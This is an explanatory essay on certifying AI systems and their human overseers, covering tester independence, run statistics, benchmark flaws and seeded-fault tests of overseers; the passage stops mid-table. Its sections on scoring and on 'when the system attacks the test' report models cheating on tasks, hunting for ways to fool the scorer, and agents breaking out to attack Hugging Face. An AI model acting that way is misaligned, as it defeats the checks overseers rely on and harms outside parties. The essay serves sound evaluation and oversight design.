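# Certification tests for AI systems and their human overseers, and whether testers can be independent of what they certify

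## What a certificate says and what an independent tester is

In certification, an outside body examines a product, an organisation or a person and states publicly that it meets a set requirement. People rely on such statements when they cannot check for themselves, as when they ride in a lift or choose a surgeon. Governments, companies and campaign groups now want something similar for artificial intelligence, especially for frontier AI, the industry's term for the most capable general-purpose models. Customers and legislators cannot see how a company trained such a model, and most would not know what to look for if they could. Certification might cover the AI system itself, and it might also cover the person who monitors the system and steps in when it goes wrong.

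### The parts of a certificate

A certificate is a statement by a named body that a system or person met a stated requirement under stated conditions. Most of the vocabulary comes from older trades, and the international standard for these terms is ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020). It calls the thing being examined the "object", which may be a product, process, installation, claim or person, among others. A requirement is a need or expectation that someone has put into words, for instance in a regulation or technical specification.

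Britain's annual vehicle inspection, the MOT, illustrates each part of a certificate. The object is one car, identified by its registration number. The requirement is a published set of minimum standards for brakes, tyres, lights and so on. The conditions are the garage, the day and the state of the car when it was tested. The period is normally a year. The certificate does not mean that the car is good overall, since the test does not cover the condition of the engine or the gearbox.

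An AI system is harder to specify in a certificate because its developer can change the model, its instructions or the tools it may use. After each change, the tester's results describe something slightly different from what is on sale. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for stricter outside scrutiny of AI companies, warns that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. It recommends that each finding come with its assumptions and lapse when one of them fails. "Model X is safe" is therefore hardly a certificate. A statement with the necessary parts might read, with invented figures: "This version of the model, with its content filter on and without internet access, refused at least 99% of a named set of requests for help with cyberattacks. Testing ended in March. This statement lapses in September, or earlier if the developer changes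 the model or the filter."

Even a sound certificate provides less than many readers suppose. It offers assurance but, as ISO/IEC point out, is not by itself a legal guarantee. Brundage and colleagues describe a similar "expectations gap" in financial auditing, where the public believes an audit rules out fraud but auditors have a more modest mandate.

### Evaluation, audit, certificate, licence

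Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of AI models and systems, or of the organisations that run them. An evaluation produces a finding, such as the share of a set of programming tasks that a model completes. It does not require anyone to decide beforehand what share would be good enough.

In an audit, a qualified party examines an organisation's records, technology and practices to find out whether its claims are accurate or whether it meets a standard. The auditor may run evaluations, read minutes, interview engineers and check that the model the organisation tested is the one it released.

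A certificate is the last step in a procedure laid down by ISO/IEC. Somebody gathers evidence by testing, inspection or audit, and somebody reviews whether that evidence is adequate. Somebody then decides whether it shows that the object fulfils the requirement, and the certification body issues its statement only if the decision is favourable. Much AI testing stops after the evidence has been gathered.

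A licence is an authority's permission to do something that the law otherwise forbids. The authority can attach conditions or refuse on grounds that no test covers. A driving licence, for example, permits a person to drive a car, while an MOT certificate reports on the car itself. People confuse licences with certificates partly because an authority may demand a certificate before it grants a licence. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* describes policy proposals that include independent organisations to certify models against specific claims or requirements, and a government body to assess and approve AI systems before release. The government body's approval would be a licence, even if it were called something else.

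### First, second and third parties

Checks are classified by the examiner's relationship to the product. If the owner of a used car checks the brakes before selling it, that is a first-party check, because the provider is also the examiner. If a buyer brings a mechanic, that is a second-party check, made on behalf of someone who means to use the car. If an MOT garage that is neither selling nor buying the car tests it, that is a third-party test. ISO/IEC reserve the word "certification" for third-party statements and call a provider's statement about its own product a declaration. The "system cards" in which AI developers publish test results for their new models are mostly declarations in this sense.

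If the owner hires the mechanic and tells him what to look at and what to write, the check is still first-party. Under the ISO/IEC standard, an outside body that acts for the provider and under its control does first-party work, as when a consultant performs internal audits. So working for a separate organization does little to show that a tester is independent. The standard also counts regulators who protect consumers as second parties, because they represent users. A government institute that tests AI models may be a second party too, although most writers on AI call it a third party.

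A third party can still have a stake in the result. A garage that both inspects and repairs cars earns money when a car fails, but may lose a regular customer if it fails the car too often. The standard therefore separates independence, which is freedom from another's control, from impartiality, which is objectivity about the outcome.

An AI test involves five roles. The developer builds the system. The tester, who may also be called an evaluator, assessor or auditor, gathers the evidence. The overseer watches the system in use, notices its failures and intervenes. Overseers can be certified too; *What is certification?* (2021), from the IAF, the former international forum of accreditation bodies, includes persons alongside products, processes and systems. Someone must also sign off, approving or refusing release based on the results, and for frontier models that is generally someone at the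 developer. The public relies on the result, though most people will never read the report.

### What outside testers of frontier AI do today

Most third-party work on frontier AI today is evaluation or limited audit, and very little is certification in the strict sense. Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field as of December 2025 and concluded that frontier AI auditing, as they define it, "does not yet exist". Their demanding definition requires deep access to non-public information, and several of the contributors work for organisations that might carry out such audits. Even so, the practice they describe falls well short of a vehicle inspection. Most outside evaluators could only send queries to a model and read the answers, as a customer would. They typically tested once, on terms rarely made public, and companies often updated their systems afterwards without giving them access to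 test again.

AI companies also make modest claims for outside testing. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists three uses for outside testers: confirming the developer's own tests, trying different methods on the same safety claim, and supplying expertise or capacity the developer lacks. The forum excludes wider auditing and legal compliance checks from its scope, and it acknowledges that evaluators have no technical standards to follow. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) presents third-party evaluations as additional evidence for claims about a model's capabilities and safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI models can do on their own, lists its model evaluations in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Most are labeled "Partnership", but one, on the Chinese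 models DeepSeek and Qwen, had no company involvement. METR says it does these evaluations partly as pilots for third-party arrangements.

Some newer arrangements go deeper by having outside testers work inside a developer. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, named four groups of these embedded evaluators: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Goodfire's findings are chiefly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish what it discovers. These evaluations and audits are limited in scope and end in a report, which can be valuable without stating that a model has passed.

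Formal certification exists for some AI products. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points to AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps) with quarterly retesting. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, and so has an interest in the market's growth. Law and policy lag behind. The voluntary accord that six AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 calls for outside assessment but, as Desai notes, doesn't define who may do it. Three US states have laid the groundwork for audits of frontier models, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

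### Counting a tester's mistakes

Suppose a tester reads 1,000 records of an AI agent at work, and that in 50 of them the agent really did something it should not have done. The counts, again invented, might come out like this:

| | Real failure | Sound | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tester flags it | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Tester passes it | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of real failures that a tester detects, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. The false alarm rate is the share of sound cases that the tester wrongly flags, here 95 out of 950, or 10%. Both numbers are needed, because a tester could reach 100% sensitivity by flagging everything or avoid all false alarms by flagging nothing. Overall accuracy is a misleading substitute. The tester in the table judges 895 records correctly, while someone who passed every record unread would judge 950 correctly and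 find no failures.

The same two rates describe an overseer, who sees the cases during live work. Because real failures are rare, an overseer with the rates in the table would find that 95 of 135 alarms were false, and might well start to take alarms less seriously.

In practice, the tester does not know the true number of failures given in the first column. A tester who has found 40 cannot tell from that figure whether there were 50 or 400.

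Both rates can also look excellent when the test measures the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its users say it measures. Without it, a certificate can mislead even if the tester marks every answer correctly. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a biological weapons assessment made up of questions about pathogens. A high score might mean that a model could help someone make a weapon, or only that it knows a lot of microbiology. Hacking exercises have the same weakness, since a model may solve them because it is good at puzzles and be far less capable against a real target.

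### Three kinds of independence

A tester is financially independent if its income and prospects do not depend on the result. It is informationally independent if it can choose what to examine and can publish what it finds. Two checkers are statistically independent if an error by one does not make an error by the other more likely on the same case. A tester can have one kind of independence without the others, but announcements of "independent" assessment rarely specify which kind.

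METR comes close to financial independence. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that METR discloses using AI companies' products without paying for all the computing power, and that it otherwise takes no payment from the companies or their employees. Yet when METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required "review and approval" of the post. Even if a company with a right of approval cuts nothing, readers of a favourable report can't be sure the tester could have published an unfavourable one. Control over what a tester may examine raises similar doubts. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in the November assessments at OpenAI, the company in many cases approves the members of the outside team and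 chooses which staff they can speak to.

A tester could also have informational independence without financial independence. A consultancy might take a large fee from a developer under a contract that lets it examine whatever it likes and publish without approval, but it would still have a good reason to want the developer to hire it again next year.

Statistical independence concerns whether testers tend to miss the same failures. The first tester missed 10 of the 50 real failures. Suppose a second tester also misses a fifth of all failures. If the two err independently, the second will catch about 8 of those 10, and about 2 will get past both. If both use the same questions and scoring rules, they may miss the same 10, and the second test adds nothing. This can happen even if neither tester has financial ties to the developer or has signed away the right to publish, just as two honest garages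 with the same faulty brake gauge would pass the same bad cars. A contract can settle who pays and who publishes, but someone has to measure whether two testers share blind spots.

The people who know most about a system are usually close to its maker. Brundage and colleagues write that a company's statements about its own system may draw on inside knowledge but lack credibility, while outsiders with no conflict of interest often lack the access they need to assess the risk. The problem extends to people's careers and friendships. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard who has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths professionally with those they assess. METR discloses that it works from a research centre that also hosts staff of AI companies, and that some of the people on one of its projects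 had close personal relationships with such staff.

Excluding everyone with such ties would remove many of the people who can recognise a subtle fault, and a field of a few dozen organisations has few of them. If they stay, readers have to judge their ties as well as their findings.

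## Stating the claim and building the test for an AI system

Suppose an online shop wants an AI agent to handle refunds. The agent would read a customer's message, look up the order and send the money, and nobody at the shop would check the smaller payments. The shop asks an outside tester to certify the agent before it goes live. Like any tester, this one must first write down what the certificate will claim, because the tasks, the scoring and the number of runs all depend on that claim.

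### Writing the claim

The claim "The refund agent is reliable" is too vague to test. A testable claim, with invented details, might read: "Version 4.2 of the agent, which can see the order database and pay up to £200 without approval, serves customers writing in English on the shop's website. In fewer than 1% of requests, it pays a refund that the shop's written policy forbids." This specifies the version, tools, users, setting and tolerated failure rate.

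The claim is about the whole agent, including its tools and instructions, and testing the language model alone would cover only one component. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises advice on this from Singapore's AI safety institute, which suggests that testers identify the risks of the particular use, build a realistic environment, and measure both the result and how the system reached it.

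The tester, developer and customer each know different things about the system. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline from the American standards agency, distinguishes verification from validation. Verification checks a system against the specification its makers worked to, while validation checks that it meets the needs of a particular use and so requires knowledge of that use. A model's developer could verify the model, but only the shop knows its own refund policy and customers. A tester who talks only to the developer will therefore probably verify the system without validating it.

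The tester shouldn't decide what failure rate to tolerate, because that is a business decision or, for some systems, a political one. If the shop gets 50,000 requests a month, a 1% failure rate allows 500 wrongful refunds a month, and 1 in 10,000 allows five. The tester can explain how much it would cost to demonstrate each rate. The French AI evaluation institute, whose advice UK AISI also summarises, recommends starting from the decision that the test will inform and asking which results would change it. If the shop would launch the agent whatever the result, it could skip the test and save the fee.

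### Whether it can and whether it will

A capability test measures what a system can do at its best. A safety test, as used here, measures what it will do under stated conditions, such as whether the refund agent pays a customer who lies about a missing parcel. The shop's claim is about what its agent will do. Much of the testing of frontier models measures capability instead, because a developer whose model can't carry out a serious cyberattack doesn't have to prove that it would refuse. METR concentrated on capability in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol for a similar reason. It considers capability the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control for current models, though it expects models' inclinations to matter more as they improve.

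A low score on a test of dangerous capabilities is reassuring only if the tester tried hard to get a high one. A model that fails a hacking task may lack the skill, or the tester may have given it a confusing prompt, too little time or the wrong tools. A real attacker would keep trying, so testers try to bring out the best the model can do, which they call capability elicitation. They rewrite prompts to reduce refusals, supply tools and allow more attempts. OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol alongside the final one, and access to the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering.

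NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of public AI institutes, warns that testers may overfit during elicitation, tuning the prompts so closely to the test items that the score overstates what the model can do elsewhere. The guidance asks testers to record each change, the reason for it and its effect. Testers can also reduce this risk by tuning on one set of tasks and scoring on another.

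In a safety test, the tester should leave the product as customers will get it, with its filters and standard instructions in place, and work on creating difficult situations, such as forged receipts, angry customers, and messages with hidden instructions to the agent. Even then, the result holds only if the agent behaves the same way outside the test, and some models can tell when they are being tested.

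### Choosing tasks that represent the claim

The tester can try only a small share of the requests the agent will face. If the tester draws a random sample from last year's requests, the failure rate in the test estimates the failure rate in use, provided next year's customers are similar. Difficult cases written by hand will probably expose more faults, but the share the agent fails doesn't estimate its failure rate in ordinary use. Both kinds of test are worth running, with their results reported separately.

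Testers of language models often use a benchmark, a ready-made set of tasks with a scoring method. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well benchmark tasks match what their builders claim to measure. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, and 29 experts analysed the 445 that introduced a suitable benchmark.

About 78% of the papers defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. In 12% of cases, all the items came from readily available data, and in another 27%, some did. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and only 53% gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to.

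Convenient data can be subtly misleading. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that bans calculators, so its examiners choose numbers that people can handle on paper. A model's AIME score therefore doesn't predict how it will do with larger numbers, which are difficult for language models. Another benchmark, GSM8K, tests reasoning with school word problems, but these also require reading comprehension and arithmetic, so a model that reasons well but multiplies badly loses marks. The reviewers recommend testing such side skills separately.

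The review stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without going through a conference. Two experts who coded the same papers agreed only moderately well, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. I would not rely on the exact percentages, but coding differences are unlikely to explain a figure as low as 16% for statistical testing.

A tester with several benchmarks to choose from can compare them using two checks from psychology, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets out. Convergent validity means that scores on different tests of the same ability should rise and fall together across models. Discriminant validity means that those scores should be distinguishable from scores on tests of other abilities. If a benchmark for cyberattacks ranks models exactly as a general knowledge quiz does, it may measure little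 that is specific to cyberattacks.

### How many runs the claim needs

Suppose the tester sends the refund agent 300 requests and it makes no wrongful payment. The true failure rate could still be above zero, because a rare failure may not have come up, but the tester can work out how high the rate could plausibly be.

Call the true failure rate p. If the runs are independent, the chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

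(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. With 300 clean runs the bound is 3/300, so the tester can support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%. Supporting "below 1 in 10,000" takes about 30,000 clean runs. That many may be feasible for short conversations about refunds, but usually isn't for an agent that works for hours on each task, so claims about that agent's very rare failures have to rest partly on other evidence.

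A pass mark of zero failures also rejects many good systems. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the claimed limit, would get through 300 runs without a failure only about 22% of the time. The tester can reduce this problem by running a longer test and allowing some failures. With one failure in n runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 4.7/n, so around 475 runs would still support "below 1%".

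Retesting makes it easier for an unreliable agent to pass. An agent that fails exactly 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 300 runs in a row without a failure. If the developer can repeat the test five times and submit the best result, that chance rises above 20%. The certificate should therefore state how many times the test was attempted.

All of this assumes that each run provides new information. Language models can respond differently to the same request, so testers often repeat each scenario. Suppose the 300 runs were 30 scenarios repeated ten times each, and results within a scenario had a correlation of 0.3. A standard correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3, which is 3.7. This leaves about 81 effective runs and raises the upper bound to about 3.7%, so the 300 clean runs don't support a claim of "below 3%", let alone "below 1%". If all ten repeats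 always came out the same way, the tester would in effect have 30 runs and a bound of about 10%.

The tester can't estimate the correlation from a test with no failures, because the results don't vary. The estimate has to come from earlier tests or a pilot, and the report should state the value the tester assumed. Using 300 different scenarios once each largely avoids the problem.

When a test does produce a mixture of passes and failures, testers can use more refined methods, such as the statistical model proposed in NIST's report AI 800-3. The model separates the difficulty of individual questions from other variation, and estimates accuracy on the wider range of questions that a benchmark is supposed to represent. NIST tried it on 22 models and three benchmarks, and found that in many cases it measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

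### Fixing the scoring before the results come in

The tester should write down the scoring rules and the pass mark before the first scored run, because once the results are in, everyone can see which rule would give the answer they want. The rules also have to cover cases such as crashes, refusals and timeouts. If software does the scoring, NAAIMES recommends checking it against human judgement on a representative sample. It also warns that deciding to automate can push testers towards abilities that are easy to score by machine.

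METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much can depend on one rule. METR reports a "50% time horizon", which eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains as the estimated time people would need for tasks that the AI completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR used more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day. The model often cheated, by which METR means that it exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods that the task ruled out. In one task it extracted hidden code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depends on what METR does with such attempts:

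| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR regards none of these figures as a robust measurement. Its usual rule is sensible, and METR had it in place beforehand, so nobody can accuse it of choosing the rule to suit the result. But how cheating should be scored depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is that a model follows instructions, every attempt to cheat is a failure, whether or not it worked. If the claim is that a model is incapable of long engineering projects, counting cheats as failures may understate its ability, since a model that cheated might also have managed the task honestly. Discarding the cheats left METR with no data for several of the most informative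 long tasks, so that choice isn't neutral either. METR still concluded that the model fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, relying on other scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

Scores also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules a player has to discover, and its scores compare a model's efficiency with that of human players. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness that carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with a harness that also preserved its private reasoning between requests and condensed long histories. Astra's score on the standard harness also varied from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on the reasoning effort the testers selected.

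OpenAI had already reported a similar result for its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with the same two features switched on. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher score, but testing with those features on is reasonable, since its products use them.

ARC Prize reports and labels both of Astra's scores, 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% on the other. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies. The other score is closer to what Astra can do in its maker's own set-up, and a tester who had certified 62.7% as the limit of Astra's ability would have been badly wrong. Comparisons that mix the two harnesses are misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's launch coverage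 compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a very large gain.

### Faulty questions and leaked answers

Careful scoring rules don't help if the answer key is wrong. SWE-bench Verified, for a time the standard test of AI programming, consists of 500 problems from open-source software projects. The model reads a bug report and writes a fix, which is accepted if it passes hidden software tests. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 candidate problems. When progress slowed at around 80%, OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to flaws in the test.

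OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its models, o3, hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the set. In one problem, the hidden tests required a function with a particular name that the description never mentioned, so the tests rejected many correct solutions. In another, the tests covered three bugs, but the description covered only one.

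The 59.4% applies only to problems that a model found difficult. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set, so a model with no prior knowledge of the benchmark could be expected to score at most about 84%. Some models did have prior knowledge. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its written reasoning mentioned a detail from the software's later release notes. When OpenAI probed its own models and those of Anthropic and Google, all of them could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. Faulty tests lowered scores while leaked answers raised them, and a model's score increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark it had seen in training.

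OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement and withdrew the recommendation about five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. A review assisted by AI agents found 200 broken tasks, and human engineers found 249. The best score on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Even by the lower count, only about 73% of the tasks are sound, so a model scoring 80.3% must have passed some of the broken ones.

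Some of these passes may come from tests that are too lenient. The engineers judged that the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks was that an incomplete fix could pass. The February audit had looked only at problems that a model often failed, which is a poor way to find lenient tests. A tester should audit passes as well as failures. Which error is more dangerous depends on the claim. Lenient scoring could get an unreliable refund agent certified, while overly strict scoring could make a model look incapable of a cyberattack it could carry out.

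Models can also copy published answers during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

The obvious remedy is to write new items and keep them private. Testers can hold back a spare set and embed a unique string in the files so that developers can filter them out of training data. If the model runs on its developer's computers, the questions end up there too, so the two parties need to agree in the contract what the developer may do with them. In July 2026 NIST launched a programme that tests models on data their developers can't see, beginning with quantum science, genomics and public safety video. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark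 Performance*, NIST cautioned that early results should not be taken to predict performance across all real-world uses, and that publishing them does not imply government endorsement.

When test questions are secret, outsiders can't find faults in them. OpenAI could audit the two SWE-bench sets partly because the problems were public. Canada's AI safety institute, whose advice UK AISI also summarises, favours disclosing a test's purpose and method but withholding dangerous details and material that could contaminate later tests. A tester could also let a second organisation inspect the secret questions in confidence.

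### When the system attacks the test

In July 2026, a test of hacking ability at OpenAI led to a real break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an AI agent must exploit a specified software weakness and retrieve hidden data, the "flag", as proof. To measure what the models could do, OpenAI ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but roughly 1,200 of them communicated with one another and about 700 took part in the attack.

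OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, to investigate. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they conclude that the agents' main motive was to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answer key. The agents had already found an illegitimate way to produce the flags, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them and were looking for ways to fool it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the agents could have cheated successfully without accessing Hugging Face.

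OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives more weight than METR's account to agents looking for solutions online. The two accounts overlap, and in both the agents were trying to get a passing mark. METR's conclusion also comes with caveats, because the investigators had over a thousand very long records to read and delegated much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

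Faulty questions also contributed to this incident. Of the benchmark's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by an OpenAI model before the incident, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed. METR reports that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had an impossible task, which the benchmark's makers had included by accident. A model given an impossible task on a programming test loses a mark, but in this incident agents that kept going caused real damage. Testers should confirm that each task has a solution, and give the system a way to report that it can't find one.

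The scorer should also run where the system under test can neither read nor alter it, and the tester should assume that a capable system will look for it. Runs need to be isolated from one another as well, because it is dangerous for agents to share their discoveries and doing so makes their runs dependent. The 3/n calculation requires independent runs, so it does not apply to 1,200 agents that share what they find.

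Someone with the power to stop the test also has to watch it while it runs. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the intrusion. OpenAI says it is now building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and using more computing power for monitoring. Reducing safeguards and allowing long hours of work make a capability test more convincing but also more dangerous to run, so the test's budget should include containment from the start.

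### Running the test and reporting it

A short trial will reveal many faults in the set-up before they affect the result. For *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, first checked that it could reproduce OpenAI's published score for GPT-5.4. If a tester can't reproduce a known result, a new one from the same set-up deserves little trust. After the trial, the tester freezes the system version, the harness and the scoring rules, then runs the test. If a fault turns up partway through, the tester should correct it, record the change and rerun all affected items. Reading a sample of the full records, including those of successful attempts, may reveal cheating that the scores don't show.

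There is no settled form for the report. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations as "only beginning to emerge". A useful report on the refund agent would give the claim word for word and describe how the tester chose the requests. It would state that the agent handled 300 different requests once each and made no wrongful payment, and that the 95% upper bound is therefore 1%. It would also list the harness and settings, any earlier attempts, discarded runs and changes to the scoring, and the cases the tester left out, such as customers writing in other languages.

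## Testing the human who oversees the system

The refund agent in the shop example can pay up to £200 on its own. Suppose it only recommends a decision for larger sums, and an employee reads the file and then approves or blocks the payment. Testing the agent doesn't show how often that employee would stop a bad refund. An overseer who approves everything adds cost and delay without making the process safer.

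### What EU law requires

Several countries, including Argentina and South Africa, require human involvement in automated decisions. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes those rules as less specific than the EU's AI Act. The Act's oversight duties cover "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. They probably wouldn't cover the shop's refund agent.

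The Act places one set of duties on the developer, which it calls the provider. *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires the developer to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. The developer must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends.

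A second set of duties falls on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Neither article sets a pass mark or a minimum time per case, and Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. Requiring overseers to be aware of automation bias is also a weak safeguard, since a person can know all about it and still follow bad advice.

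These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new date is 2 December 2027 for systems that count as high-risk because of their use, such as hiring tools, and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The regulation also softened a separate duty on AI literacy, so employers must support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

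### Checklist or test

Langer and colleagues expect compliance checks to fall somewhere between a checklist and an experiment. An auditor with a checklist might confirm that the overseer has been trained and warned about automation bias, and that the system has a stop button. This takes little effort, but an overseer who misses most errors could still pass. Some companies offer even less evidence. Teams often point to an organisational chart and assume that it proves oversight, according to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

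In an experiment, overseers monitor the system for a set period while a tester records whether they detect faulty outputs, step in when necessary and override correctly. Langer and colleagues give no trial results, and they acknowledge that such studies need expertise in psychology, cost a lot and may not carry over from one workplace to another. They suggest combining experiments with checklists, for instance by adding an experiment when a checklist gives unclear results. But a fully ticked checklist looks clear, so it would not prompt an experiment. It would be better to use the checklist to establish whether a stop button exists and who may press it, and always test whether the overseer notices errors.

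Some errors are difficult to test for because experts don't agree on what counts as one. Fairness has several definitions that no system can satisfy at once, so a tester can measure how well an overseer detects unfair decisions only in cases where qualified people agree that the decision was unfair. The certificate should cover only those cases.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) set out a broader framework, developed from a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. The least demanding form of oversight is taking over when the system fails. Detecting errors is harder, and the most demanding form is for the person and the system to do better together than either would alone. A certificate should state which of these the tester examined, because a person who can take over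 after an obvious breakdown may still miss an error that looks plausible. The test described next measures error detection.

### Planting known errors

A tester needs cases with known answers to find out what an overseer misses. Ordinary work doesn't supply them, since nobody knows how many errors passed unnoticed. The tester therefore mixes seeded faults, cases in which the AI is known to be wrong, into the overseer's normal work. The same method can measure what professional testers miss.

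Testers first state the claim they will test, as they do for the AI system. For the shop, it might read, "Using the current screen and handling up to 100 cases a day, the overseer blocks at least 80% of forbidden refunds above £200 and no more than 5% of legitimate ones."

The tester then collects faults, preferably from past cases in which the agent went wrong and experienced staff have confirmed the right answer. Invented faults can fill gaps, but they tend to be too obvious. The tester also needs sound cases with confirmed answers, because without them the tester can't tell whether a blocked payment in the ordinary queue was a false alarm or a good catch.

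The planted cases look like any others in the queue and include the agent's recommendation and its reasons. The overseer should know that the shop plants cases but not which ones. Someone must also make sure no money leaves the shop if the overseer approves a planted refund.

For each case, the tester records whether the overseer flagged it, how long that took, and whether the payment actually stopped. The tester then has to explain the misses. Gaube and colleagues list three things an overseer must be able to do to detect a problem: get the relevant information, notice it, and interpret it correctly. If the forged receipt never appeared on the screen, retraining the overseer would not help, and the shop should change what the screen shows.

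### Skill and the threshold for flagging

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, an idea from the psychology of perception. Each case arouses some degree of suspicion in the overseer, who flags any case that exceeds a personal threshold. Faulty cases arouse more suspicion on average, but some sound cases arouse more than some faulty ones. Two overseers can therefore get different results because one is better at telling faulty cases from sound ones, or because one has a lower threshold.

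Discrimination, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average suspicion aroused by faulty cases and by sound ones, measured in standard deviations. The tester calculates it from sensitivity and the false alarm rate:

d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal, bell-shaped curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(90%) is about 1.28. The threshold, c, is minus half the sum of the same two z values. A threshold of zero is neutral, and a positive one means the overseer is reluctant to flag.

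Consider two overseers who each review 10,000 cases, of which 100 are faulty:

| | Overseer A | Overseer B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 60% |
| False alarm rate | 10% | 1% |
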